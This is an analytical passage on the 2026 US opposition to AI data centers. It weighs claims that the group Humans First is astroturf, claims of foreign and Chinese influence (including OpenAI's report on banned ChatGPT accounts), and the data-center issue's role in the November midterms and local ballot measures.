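In June, Parker Thayer noticed that the privacy policy on Humans First's website mentioned Action Network, an online platform for raising money and organizing events. Thayer is an investigator at the Capital Research Center, a right-wing group that looks into nonprofits. Action Network markets itself as a tool for building "progressive" power. Berrien wrote in the Daily Wire article *Fake MAGA?* that the platform serves only causes on the left and that a genuinely right-leaning group would be unlikely to choose it or qualify for it. Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm backs a pro-AI super PAC, called the discovery "concerning".

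The choice of software is weak evidence of who controls Humans First. The group had a left wing until April, and progressive organizers could have set up its sign-up forms on a platform they already knew. The conservatives who took over may not have replaced it by June. This explanation is only a guess, and the discovery was still embarrassing for a group announcing a conservative revolt.

Berrien also argued that water, energy and noise have historically mattered more to environmentalists than to Republican voters. That may have been true in the past, but in the University of Virginia's 2026 survey, opponents in both parties mentioned water and power most often.

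Five days after the protests, *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) publicized an Innovation Council report on anti-AI groups. The council's name is nearly the same as that of Schachtel's employer, so the report is probably not independent support for his charge.

Other opponents attacked Kremer as too rebellious. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of the super PAC that Andreessen's firm backs, compared her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille. He told Transformer that no one was better at "storming buildings and rallying people to extreme causes". This criticism fits poorly with the claim that her conservatism is a disguise, and it suggests that some of her critics objected mainly to her goals.

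### How the group replied

Allen denied that anyone had used him. "I have not been head-hunted and stooged", he told NBC News, adding that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. He thought Schachtel could not believe that progressives and conservatives might agree about AI.

CAIS denied that effective altruists had influenced it to plant conservatives in Humans First. It wrote on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". Effective altruists had helped to fund CAIS, though it may since have fallen out with them.

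Kremer said in August that she had not known what effective altruism was "until a couple months ago", and that some of her team probably still did not. In May she had told the Washington Examiner that the people writing "grifter stories" about her were the real grifters, and that many others had taken money from big AI companies and would not dare speak out. She had a point about Schachtel if he was already working for a pro-AI group.

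Jeremy Ornstein, one of Humans First's organizers, told NBC News that same week in March about CAIS's role and the loan, and an organizer at the town hall told Spitfire News about CAIS when its reporter asked. But Schachtel complained that the group's website did not name its founders. Someone who signed up online could easily have missed the connection to CAIS.

### Money, control and sincerity

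Astroturfing means passing off a campaign run or funded by an organized interest as a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. Whether Humans First fits that description depends on who paid for it, who controls it and whether the protesters are sincere. The evidence on each question is quite different.

The claim about money is largely right about how the group started. The group began with a loan from CAIS, which had received millions from effective altruist donors, though nobody has traced their money into the loan. Schachtel calls the group's complaints about "Big AI" hypocritical because, in his view, Dustin Moskovitz funds the group indirectly. His charge depends heavily on the word "indirectly", but the group could settle the matter by publishing the terms of the loan and a list of its large donors.

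It is harder to establish that CAIS controls Humans First. CAIS's staff set up the group and helped choose its conservative leader, and an unpaid loan gives the lender some influence over the borrower. The May letter asking Trump to approve powerful AI models before release also closely fits CAIS's concerns. But Humans First rejects a national pause on data centers, which people who fear human extinction have an obvious reason to want, and many of the advisers and staff it took on after the rebrand came from MAGA politics. CAIS clearly shaped the group at the start, but none of Kremer's critics has produced proof that it was still running the group in July, such as a board appointed by CAIS, conditions attached to the loan, or messages telling Kremer what to do.

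There is almost no evidence that the protesters are insincere. Logan Dobson, of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, said that zooming in on photographs in a Humans First post showed that the protesters were AI-generated. Transformer reported that this was apparently incorrect, and reporters met real protesters in several states. The people in Kenilworth mostly knew Humans First only by name and were already fighting the data center. Even Schachtel accepts that people like Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck may be genuinely uneasy about AI. He says effective altruists "harvested" such views rather than creating them. His complaint is about the organizers, and it makes little sense unless the discontent was real.

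The March town hall is a slightly harder case, because some people there had come to the subject through the AI safety movement. One man told a Spitfire News reporter that he came because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about AI causing human extinction. Others had more ordinary worries. A student feared that entry-level jobs would disappear, and a therapist was concerned about patients turning to chatbots. The reporter was skeptical of the organizers but found that the people she spoke to at length were thoughtful.

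She also described a rival theory from critics, who had told POLITICO that groups like CAIS, which has received money from people in the technology industry, are a "smokescreen" that helps the biggest AI companies get the rules they want. CAIS disputed this too. Critics of Humans First therefore disagree about whether it serves the AI industry or the industry's enemies.

Democrats called the Tea Party astroturf in 2009 because organizations with wealthy donors helped run and publicize its rallies. People still came to the rallies because they were angry. The same could be true of Humans First, although its crowds were far smaller.

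### European donors and the $39 million

The accusation about foreign money first targeted donors in Europe. In April 2026 the American Energy Institute, a nonprofit that promotes fossil fuels, reported that foreign donors had given more than $39 million to 12 American groups opposing data centers. Its staff compiled the figure from tax filings, annual reports and grant databases, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Foreign Dark Money Claims Collide With Anger Over Wyoming Data Centers* (2026).

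The main donor, Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss, had given nearly $14 million to four of the groups by March 2026, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*. About $7.5 million went to the Indivisible Project, $4.4 million to Americans for Financial Reform, $2.1 million to the Sierra Club and $50,000 to Greenpeace USA. The Daily Wire's *Left-Wing Foreign Billionaires Fund Groups Trying To Cripple AI Infrastructure* lists another $6.4 million for GAIA, an alliance that campaigns against waste incinerators.

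These sums include all the money the donors gave the groups, whatever its purpose. Most of these organizations work mainly on other issues, and a spokesperson for the Wyss Foundation told Fox News that its grants were for "completely unrelated issues". The timing also fits the theory poorly. One of the best-documented grants, $1.3 million to the education arm of Americans for Financial Reform, dates from 2024, before the group signed a December 2025 letter calling for a national moratorium on data centers.

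The institute could fairly answer that money for one campaign frees up money for another. A grant for climate work helps pay the rent and salaries of an organization that also fights data centers. Even so, the $39 million would only be an upper limit on what these donors gave the 12 groups to fight data centers, and the true amount could be very small.

The list overlaps only slightly with the July 18 protests. Indivisible is on it, and at least one local Indivisible chapter took part. Nobody has traced any of the money to Humans First.

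### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's report

The Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published on May 18, was the most influential report in Washington. The institute promotes bitcoin and argues that American security depends on leading the world in computing infrastructure. Sam Lyman, a former speechwriter for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wrote the report. He describes foreign influence coming from state media, a network of left-wing nonprofits and billionaires such as Wyss.

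Chinese state outlets did run stories blaming data centers for rising American electricity bills. Lyman points out that China pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centers. This is a double standard, but the outlets published the stories under their own names, and American newspapers had published many stories on the same subject, as WIRED's *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* notes. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, thinks Chinese state media are much more interested in promoting China's own data centers.

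The most serious part of the report concerns a network of nonprofits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai. He put about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. Organizations in his network supplied roughly a quarter of the budget of CodePink, an antiwar group that his wife co-founded. In January 2026 CodePink criticized Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Wyoming, calling them part of a "new Cold War on China". Singham and the nonprofits deny taking orders from any government.

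Foreign-linked money reached at least one group that campaigns against data centers, but whether it had much effect is a separate question. On a Sunday in May, CodePink posted a video opposing Stratos, Kevin O'Leary's project in Utah. The video had 356 likes by early Monday afternoon, according to Fox News. At the end of that month, 71% of voters polled in Box Elder County opposed the project.

Lyman's largest figure is the more than $2 billion that six foreign-tied charities gave to American advocacy groups of many kinds. He writes that a "significant portion" of that money now reaches the organizations driving the campaign against data centers, but the only total he gives for such organizations is the American Energy Institute's $39 million, or about 2% of the $2 billion. He also finds it suspicious that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced their moratorium bill 107 days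 after the December letter. But advocacy groups write open letters to get politicians to act, and three and a half months is not especially fast.

In June the Bitcoin Policy Institute published a follow-up, *Anatomy of a Psy-op*, which counts 21 campaigns against data centers in 14 states by the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party. By the end of March the country already had 833 local groups fighting data centers. Even if the party had secretly run a separate group for each campaign, it would account for only about one in 40 of those groups.

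O'Leary used a graphic from Lyman's report in a video in May. He also claimed that his team had studied internet addresses and found "two cells inside of Utah" working for the Chinese government. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a firm that works for Democratic candidates. Both denied the claim, according to *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR investigation carried by Michigan Public. O'Leary had spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but the nonprofit's tax documents showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in other years. O'Leary did not answer NPR's requests for comment.

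Alliance for a Better Utah certainly opposed him, since it had filed a lawsuit on behalf of five Box Elder County residents. Some political advertising in the county that spring was deceptive, but it came from an American source, a Democratic firm whose ads were presented as Republican.

### What OpenAI found

The best evidence of a covert Chinese effort comes from the AI company OpenAI. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which it published on June 10, 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. One group, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology firm that worked for provincial governments.

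The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese and asked for short English comments, written as if by Americans from various backgrounds, saying that data centers were raising ordinary people's electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips, based on reporting in a real regional newspaper, about the auctions in which a grid operator buys power capacity. Accounts that were probably fake then posted the material on X with links to real news stories and hashtags such as #capacityauction.

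OpenAI did not publish a figure for how many people saw the posts, but it found that most of those it identified got little or no visible engagement. It rated the activity, apparently for both groups of accounts, as Category One, the lowest level on a scale of how far influence operations spread. Operations at that level stay on one platform, and nobody outside them picks up the material. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such threats, told reporters that "the debate existed already", and he saw no signs that the operators had succeeded in influencing it.

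OpenAI's conclusion that this Chinese campaign failed is quite persuasive, at least for the accounts it could see, because the company had a strong motive to find that it succeeded. OpenAI wants more data centers, and a successful campaign would have been a convenient explanation for the opposition. Its data would not include operators using Chinese AI models.

Graphika, a social media analysis company that had followed the debate for a year, reached a similar conclusion, telling WIRED that Americans were leading it. The exceptions were a network of accounts with AI-generated faces, which only occasionally mentioned technology companies, and some Facebook pages with administrators in Bangladesh. Axios reported that one such page, "Indiana Life", had 44,000 followers and repeatedly posted that data centers would harm the state. That is a far larger audience than anyone has documented for the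 Chinese accounts. But Graphika thinks pages like these may exist only to make money. If so, their owners post about data centers because Americans already want to read about them.

Industry groups also gave Axios examples of posts from South Asia, Africa and Poland, but could not say how many such posts came from China or its proxies. Several of the examples repeated news from American sources. Linvill said, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, though he saw no need for them.

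### The letters to the FBI and the Justice Department

On June 4, three Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to FBI Director Kash Patel and to the two chairs of Trump's science council, Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, John Joyce of Pennsylvania and Bob Latta of Ohio described evidence that "strongly suggests foreign influence campaigns" against American AI, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*. They asked for a briefing by June 18 on how the administration was investigating. Humans First happened to announce its protest on June 18.

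The three congressmen relied on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute and on *Manufactured Outrage* (2026) by Power the Future, an energy group that opposes environmentalists. In a chapter on "Hijacking MAGA", the group accuses the environmental left of having "weaponized conservative communities". According to Portuondo's *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (2026), neither report establishes direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. The reports show funding, similar messages and shared politics.

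Asked that day whether China was funding the movement, Trump said, "No, I'm not worried about it", and added that the United States and China do things to each other. His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, had said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local". TechNet, a technology industry association, welcomed the letter.

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas then requested a Justice Department investigation on June 10. Cotton (2026) granted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs and natural resources. He also noted that prosecutors had charged no one in Singham's network under the law that requires agents of foreign governments to register. On July 21, three days after the protests, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House Republicans made a similar request. Gooden (2026) cited OpenAI and the Bitcoin Policy Institute.

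The three letters draw on only a few sources, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. All three rely on the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report, which takes its $39 million figure from the American Energy Institute. OpenAI's findings are independent of these sources and point to an operation that failed.

### Conservatives who rejected the theory

Some of the sharpest replies came from the right. Dragu (2026) wrote in *Data Center Gaslighting*, an article in The New American, that "Data centers — not China and not George Soros" had raised people's electricity rates. He described a Virginia man who padded his walls and moved his bed to the basement to escape the humming, and added that "China has nothing to do with that". The New American belongs to the John Birch Society, which has campaigned against communism since the 1950s, so it would be hard to accuse the publication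 of sympathy for the Chinese government.

Dragu accepts that China would like to slow American AI and that wealthy leftists probably exploit the anger, but he argues that the complaints would exist without them. He also suggests that the real purpose of data centers may be "an inescapable digital prison for the world". He has less evidence for this than the congressmen have for their claims.

Another rebuttal, in TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment*, was that Republicans head 55% of the opposition. This appears to be Data Center Watch's old figure for the Republican share of politicians who had publicly opposed a large project, and it does not show who leads the local groups. A better rebuttal is that residents of Peculiar, Missouri, kept a data center out in October 2024, before most of the activity that Lyman describes.

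### The "No Kings" claim and the investigations since

In September the accusation of left-wing control returned, this time including foreign money. Nomani (2026), in *'No Kings' protest network behind fight against AI data centers*, reported for Fox News that the "hard-left network" behind the "No Kings" demonstrations against Trump was leading the fights against data centers and against Flock cameras, which read license plates. Singham's nonprofits were part of this network.

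She drew on her own reporting and on "The Compute War at Home", a study commissioned by Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market nonprofit in Virginia. According to the study, activists find a local grievance, attach it to a larger ideology and then carry the argument into new communities.

Indivisible helped organize the "No Kings" protests, and one of its chapters joined the July 18 event. But residents had been fighting data centers in Virginia for years before the first "No Kings" protests in June 2025. The study's model also starts with a grievance that people already have. National groups may well have spread the message and taught local groups how to organize, but that is very different from leading them.

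In *Smear Campaign Says Anti-Flock Movement Is Chinese Propaganda*, Koebler (2026) criticized the television company Sinclair for promoting the same explanation of why people dislike the cameras.

On September 23, two House committee chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, urged the Internal Revenue Service to investigate tax-exempt groups that they accused China of using against data centers (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race*). In April they had also asked the agency to examine Singham's network. Moolenaar had said in June that there were "legitimate questions" about data centers and that Americans deserved answers (Madhyamam, *OpenAI flags China-origin accounts using ChatGPT to influence US tech debate*). By early December, neither the FBI nor Congress appeared to have published any finding that China was directing or paying for the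 local opposition.

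## The September bus tour and the November elections

In August, a month after the protests, Humans First announced a national bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt". Amy Kremer had helped lead bus tours for the Tea Party Express and again after Trump lost in 2020. She argued that Big Tech forces local communities to pay for its infrastructure, as Parks reported in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'* (2026). The group sent its own staff on the tour, whereas in July it had relied on local people to hold their own rallies.

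### From Texas to Utah

The tour began in Texas on September 12. Its stop in Brigham City, Utah, on September 30 was its 29th, according to KSL's *'Data Center Revolt' tour stops in Brigham City*. At about three stops every two days, the tour moved too fast for much organizing in any one town. It is unclear how many people came to see the bus.

Kremer's daughter Kylie, a senior adviser to Humans First, helped lead the tour. She told KSL that many of the towns were very small and could not afford to fight a data center, and that she wanted to give people hope. She said opponents elsewhere were still finding technicalities to sue over, and "they're voting out their electeds". In Brigham City, she posed with a cardboard cutout of Kevin O'Leary, the developer of the Stratos project. The city is the seat of Box Elder County, where Republicans had voted out elected officials over the project in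 June.

The group's message was mild. Kylie Kremer said the group did not oppose AI or technology and was "not even anti-data center". She objected to companies forcing data centers on communities that had no say. Cathy Latham, the group's Texas director, had joined because of her concerns about AI itself, but she too spoke mostly about public involvement and said little about the details of Stratos. This was easy for the developer to answer. Paul Palandjian, the chief executive of O'Leary Digital, agreed that public sentiment matters and added that misinformation about the project had led to threats of violence against ranchers, landowners and county commissioners.

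The bus had also stopped in Lincoln, Illinois, the seat of a rural, heavily Republican county (Raju, *Data Center Revolt bus tour stops in Lincoln*, September 25, 2026).

Talcott expected the tour to make trouble for Republicans in close races, who were already trying to reconcile Trump's support for data centers with their voters' opposition. Republican candidates can't dismiss criticism as partisan so easily when it comes from a member of the Republican National Committee. But neither Illinois nor Utah had a close race for governor or the Senate, so those two stops can't have done much damage, and nobody has shown that the tour changed any votes.

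### Trump's defense and the industry's money

Trump made the candidates' problem worse by insulting people who turned down data centers, when in most polls about half of Republicans opposed having one near them. In July he was still promoting the taxes and jobs that data centers bring, but in late August he wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse them only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor". Levy (2026), in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*, described the president as coming to the industry's defense while opposition snowballed.

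Republican strategists were worried. That month the committee that runs the party's Senate campaigns circulated a memo on data centers that reportedly called them "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, according to Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*. In RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan warned that if the party ignored these concerns, voters would wonder what else it would ignore. He thought people wanted politicians to listen, and did not think they would vote for or against data centers as such.

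The industry's allies tried to change voters' minds with advertising. Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to the pro-AI super PAC Leading the Future, had about $50 million on hand at the end of August. It planned to spend millions in battleground states, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). As a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, the group can campaign on issues and usually does not have to name its donors.

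Fifty million dollars is a lot for an advocacy group, but the other side had more. Campaigns spent over $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the ad-tracking company AdImpact, cited in the Associated Press story *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) puts Democratic-aligned spending against data centers much lower, at $140 million. AdImpact's total probably includes ads that mentioned data centers only in passing, among complaints about prices or corruption.

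### Candidates change their positions

Republican candidates were moving away from Trump on data centers well before November. The Washington Post analyzed candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026 and found that the posts had gone from mostly positive about data centers to clearly negative. Republicans were the more negative of the two parties, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Democrats raised the issue in more advertisements, 127 to the Republicans' 67, according to a count MPR News (2026) published in early September. Posting a complaint is free, but advertisements cost money, and Republicans may have been less willing to spend it on the chance that opposing their own president would win votes.

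Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida, promised in his advertisements to "protect Florida families and communities from data centers", as Plautz reported in mid-July. He made the promise before the Republican primary in August. A pro-AI super PAC supported him, and its donors either did not believe the promise or expected any other candidate to be worse.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said in August that he supported a one-year moratorium on data center construction. Rogers, a mainstream Republican in a swing state, had therefore taken a harder line than Humans First, the group said to be leading the conservative revolt.

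In Wisconsin's race for governor, the Democratic nominee, David Crowley, at first opposed any moratorium. Under pressure from his Republican opponent to be tougher, he endorsed one and called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers.

Husted tried a narrower approach, sponsoring the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. Newsweek describes the bill as a last-ditch effort by Republicans in Congress, and it failed to pass.

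### The results on November 3

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and took at least five governorships from Republicans, in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. All five winners had taken a hard line on data centers, according to ABC News. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) singles out Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where companies were building many data centers.

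The role of data centers was clearer in some of these races than in others. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt approvals of new data centers. But Abbott had paused permits himself in August, so voters who only wanted a pause could have supported either candidate. Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the race for state agriculture commissioner since 1986, said that his pledge to fight data centers was critical to his victory and that ranchers everywhere worried about water. He probably did hear about water often during the campaign, but winning candidates are seldom the best judges of why they won.

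Republicans had governed Georgia, Kremer's home state, for more than twenty years.

In Ohio, Amy Acton won the governorship, and former senator Sherrod Brown beat Husted by about five points. Brown's campaign had called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". In one advertisement, Brown pointed to a huge data center under construction in Wood County and accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. The advertisement tied data centers to favors for the rich, a complaint that would have appealed to Tea Party supporters.

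South Carolina's Senate race was more surprising because the state is so Republican. Annie Andrews, a doctor, beat Senator Darline Graham after running advertisements against "Data Center Darline" that portrayed Graham as a puppet of President Trump who cared more about promoting his data center than about people's living costs. Newsweek reports that Graham took in $4.5 million from the AI industry, among the largest sums of any candidate. That money may have hurt her by making the attack more believable. But donors also give to candidates who are in trouble, so the donations are poor evidence that AI money caused her defeat. The advertisements also attacked her over Trump and the cost of living, and nobody can separate the effects of those attacks from the effect of the data center issue.

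### The local ballot measures

Local ballot measures tested opinion on data centers more directly. Voters favored limits in 40 of 41 local contests, according to a count by Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, cited in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or supported them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

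Lundry, who ran a tracker of the measures, counted 46 wins for opponents out of 47. Lundry's count and Ballotpedia's agree on Ohio's 21 measures, on the 13 defeats and on Harwood. Much of the gap seems to be in Maine, where Lundry lists seven moratoriums and Ballotpedia lists three. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), published the day after the vote, says that opponents won all but two of 41. Another figure, that 44 of 47 measures passed, can't be literally right, since 13 failed, which was a win for opponents in each case. Ballotpedia's definition is also a little loose. At least one of the Kansas measures, in Emporia, bans large battery storage systems, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

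Most of the votes were lopsided. In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, had approved four rezonings covering about 546 acres for data centers. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still chose to overturn all four. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the village's deal with the company EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant. In rural Morgan County, Illinois, near Lincoln, 88% voted for restrictions.

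These are some of the best figures on Republican voters, because Wilmington and Morgan County are in conservative areas. Even if only 60% of Wilmington's voters were Republicans and every other voter opposed the rezonings, two-thirds of the Republicans would have had to oppose them to bring the total to 80%.

Lundry also compared the results by type of measure:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restricting side |
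|---|---|---|
| Conditions on tax breaks (Perry, Ohio) | 1 | 87% |
| Advisory votes on whether residents want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rules on procedure that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

Most of the bans in the sixth row apply to data centers above 25 megawatts, so they exempt most ordinary data centers but cover the large ones that companies build for AI. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury among the Ohio towns that passed such limits. It also cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

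The results in the last row are awkward for Humans First because rules on procedure come closest to what the group asks for. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on very large developments, which is about as close to "informed consent" as a town can get, but the measure passed with only 55%. Harwood's measure would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the city approved a large industrial project, and about 75% of its 430 voters rejected it. Sprigg Township, Ohio, had to adopt zoning before it could influence a developer's plans for a data center at a former power plant. The zoning measure passed with 53% in one of the most Republican counties in the state.

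Voters were more willing to support an outright ban than a right to be consulted. Lundry's explanation is that people reject a data center they can picture but divide closely over a procedure. Wording probably accounts for much of the difference, since none of those five measures used the words "data center". Rural conservatives may also have voted against giving local government new powers.

The people who voted on these measures were not a representative sample of the country. They numbered about 260,000, well under 1% of the voters in a midterm election. In many of these towns, residents had gathered signatures to put the question on the ballot, which they were unlikely to do where most of their neighbors wanted a data center. All six local measures earlier in the year had the same outcome. Three more votes were due in December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one in Mandan, North Dakota.

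### Whether data centers cost Republicans seats

Newsweek had rated every member of Congress on AI policy, from skeptic to "booster", and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were boosters. Boosters may have been just as common among the Republicans who kept their seats. Newsweek does not give that share, but it reports that the average Republican in Congress leaned toward supporting data centers, with a score of 3.64 out of 5, while the average Democrat scored 1.97.

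If 80% of House Republicans were boosters, 15 of them chosen at random would include 13 or more boosters about 40% of the time. A wave against Republicans for reasons unrelated to AI could therefore easily have produced the same result. There was a Democratic wave, with a net gain of 262 state legislative seats by November 5, many of them in races where no candidate had an AI policy score.

Newsweek's Senate figure is worse. The magazine says that two of five defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two of five is 40%. The 60% figure is right only if it includes Graham, whom Newsweek adds because of her donations rather than her score. One of the two boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, also appears to have been a House member seeking an open Senate seat, not a defeated senator.

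Exit polls asked voters directly, and 76% opposed a data center in their community. Both NBC and CBS reported this figure, but the networks normally share one exit poll, so it is probably a single finding. According to CBS, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. The Republican figure is higher than in most summer polls but almost identical to the 63% that Gallup found in March, so it may reflect the lack of a neutral answer more than a change in opinion.

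The polls disagree widely about how much the issue mattered:

| Survey | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot.ai, half the sample | Candidates' positions influenced the vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot.ai, other half | Positions influenced the vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
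| TrueDot.ai, whole sample | Data centers were the most important issue | 3% |
| NBC poll, October | AI data centers were the country's most important issue | 3% |

A TrueDot.ai survey helps explain the confusion. In late October, the firm randomly split 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. That change alone lowered the result by 24 points. People are more likely to say an issue mattered when a pollster asks how much it did than when the pollster first asks whether it did. OpenAI paid for the survey and had a reason to prefer a low number, but randomly splitting respondents is a sound way to test the effect of a question's wording.

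By that standard, the NBC exit poll's 56% is probably too high. In the same poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the part of it people could see and vote against. That fits the results better than calling it a data center election, but the two explanations overlap, since someone who thinks a data center raised their electric bill may well tell a pollster that prices are their main concern.

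CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but that would be true even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats were already more likely to oppose data centers.

Two studies support the theory, but neither shows that anyone switched parties over data centers. Survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts, writing in Talking Points Memo, found in August that 65% of Americans opposed a local data center, including 52% of Republicans. They suggest that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have hurt them. A Hart Research exit poll released by the climate advocacy group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according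 to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But Democrats probably had an advantage on most issues that November.

A proper test would compare similar districts where the candidates differed mainly on data centers, but no such study appears to have been published by early December. The closest is an advertising analysis, cited in Reason, which found that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers but thinks they hurt Trump's party, argues that Democrats gained little by raising the issue because Republicans had turned against data centers too. Democrats in harder districts may also have used the issue more because it appealed to Republicans. Either explanation could be right, but the analysis is still evidence against the idea that the issue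 helped Democrats wherever they used it.

Data centers could still have decided a close race. Brown's five-point lead in Ohio would have disappeared if one voter in forty had switched from him to Husted. Data centers were a bigger part of that campaign than of almost any other, so Husted may have lost because of them. The war in Iran, prices, corruption and Trump's unpopularity explain the overall Republican defeat much better. Abbott's loss also suggests that a Republican could not escape the swing against the party by turning against data centers late.

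### What has happened since

Chow reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn their spending into victories. Build American AI began its campaign in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. Ohio elected Brown and Acton, Wisconsin elected Crowley, and voters in Kansas passed three local restrictions. The campaign had only nine weeks, and the results might have been worse for the industry without it.

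On November 5, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it develops data centers and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition said the industry knew that many winners had promised moratoriums and would want to deliver them. He warned that the communities that host data centers could miss out on tax revenue or on payments from technology companies.

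Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning governors it looked at supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and that 12 supported bans or moratoriums. "Stronger regulation" could include a rule that only requires a company to report its water use. But some of the 34 are Republicans, and at most two of them were not among the 32. In Wisconsin, Crowley, a Democrat, was considering rules that would make developers disclose their water and energy use and show that a community supports a project before it goes ahead. The second requirement is close to what Humans First wants.

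Trump can still stall any federal crackdown, even though Democrats control Congress. It is unclear whether the White House will soften its position. The clearest change by Republican officeholders since the election was Box Elder County's December ban on large new data centers outside its cities and towns.

Kremer's position has become more awkward. The politicians most likely to act on her complaints are now Democrats, and many of them want the moratoriums her group opposes. She also sits on the national committee of the party they defeated, whose president still wants the data centers built.
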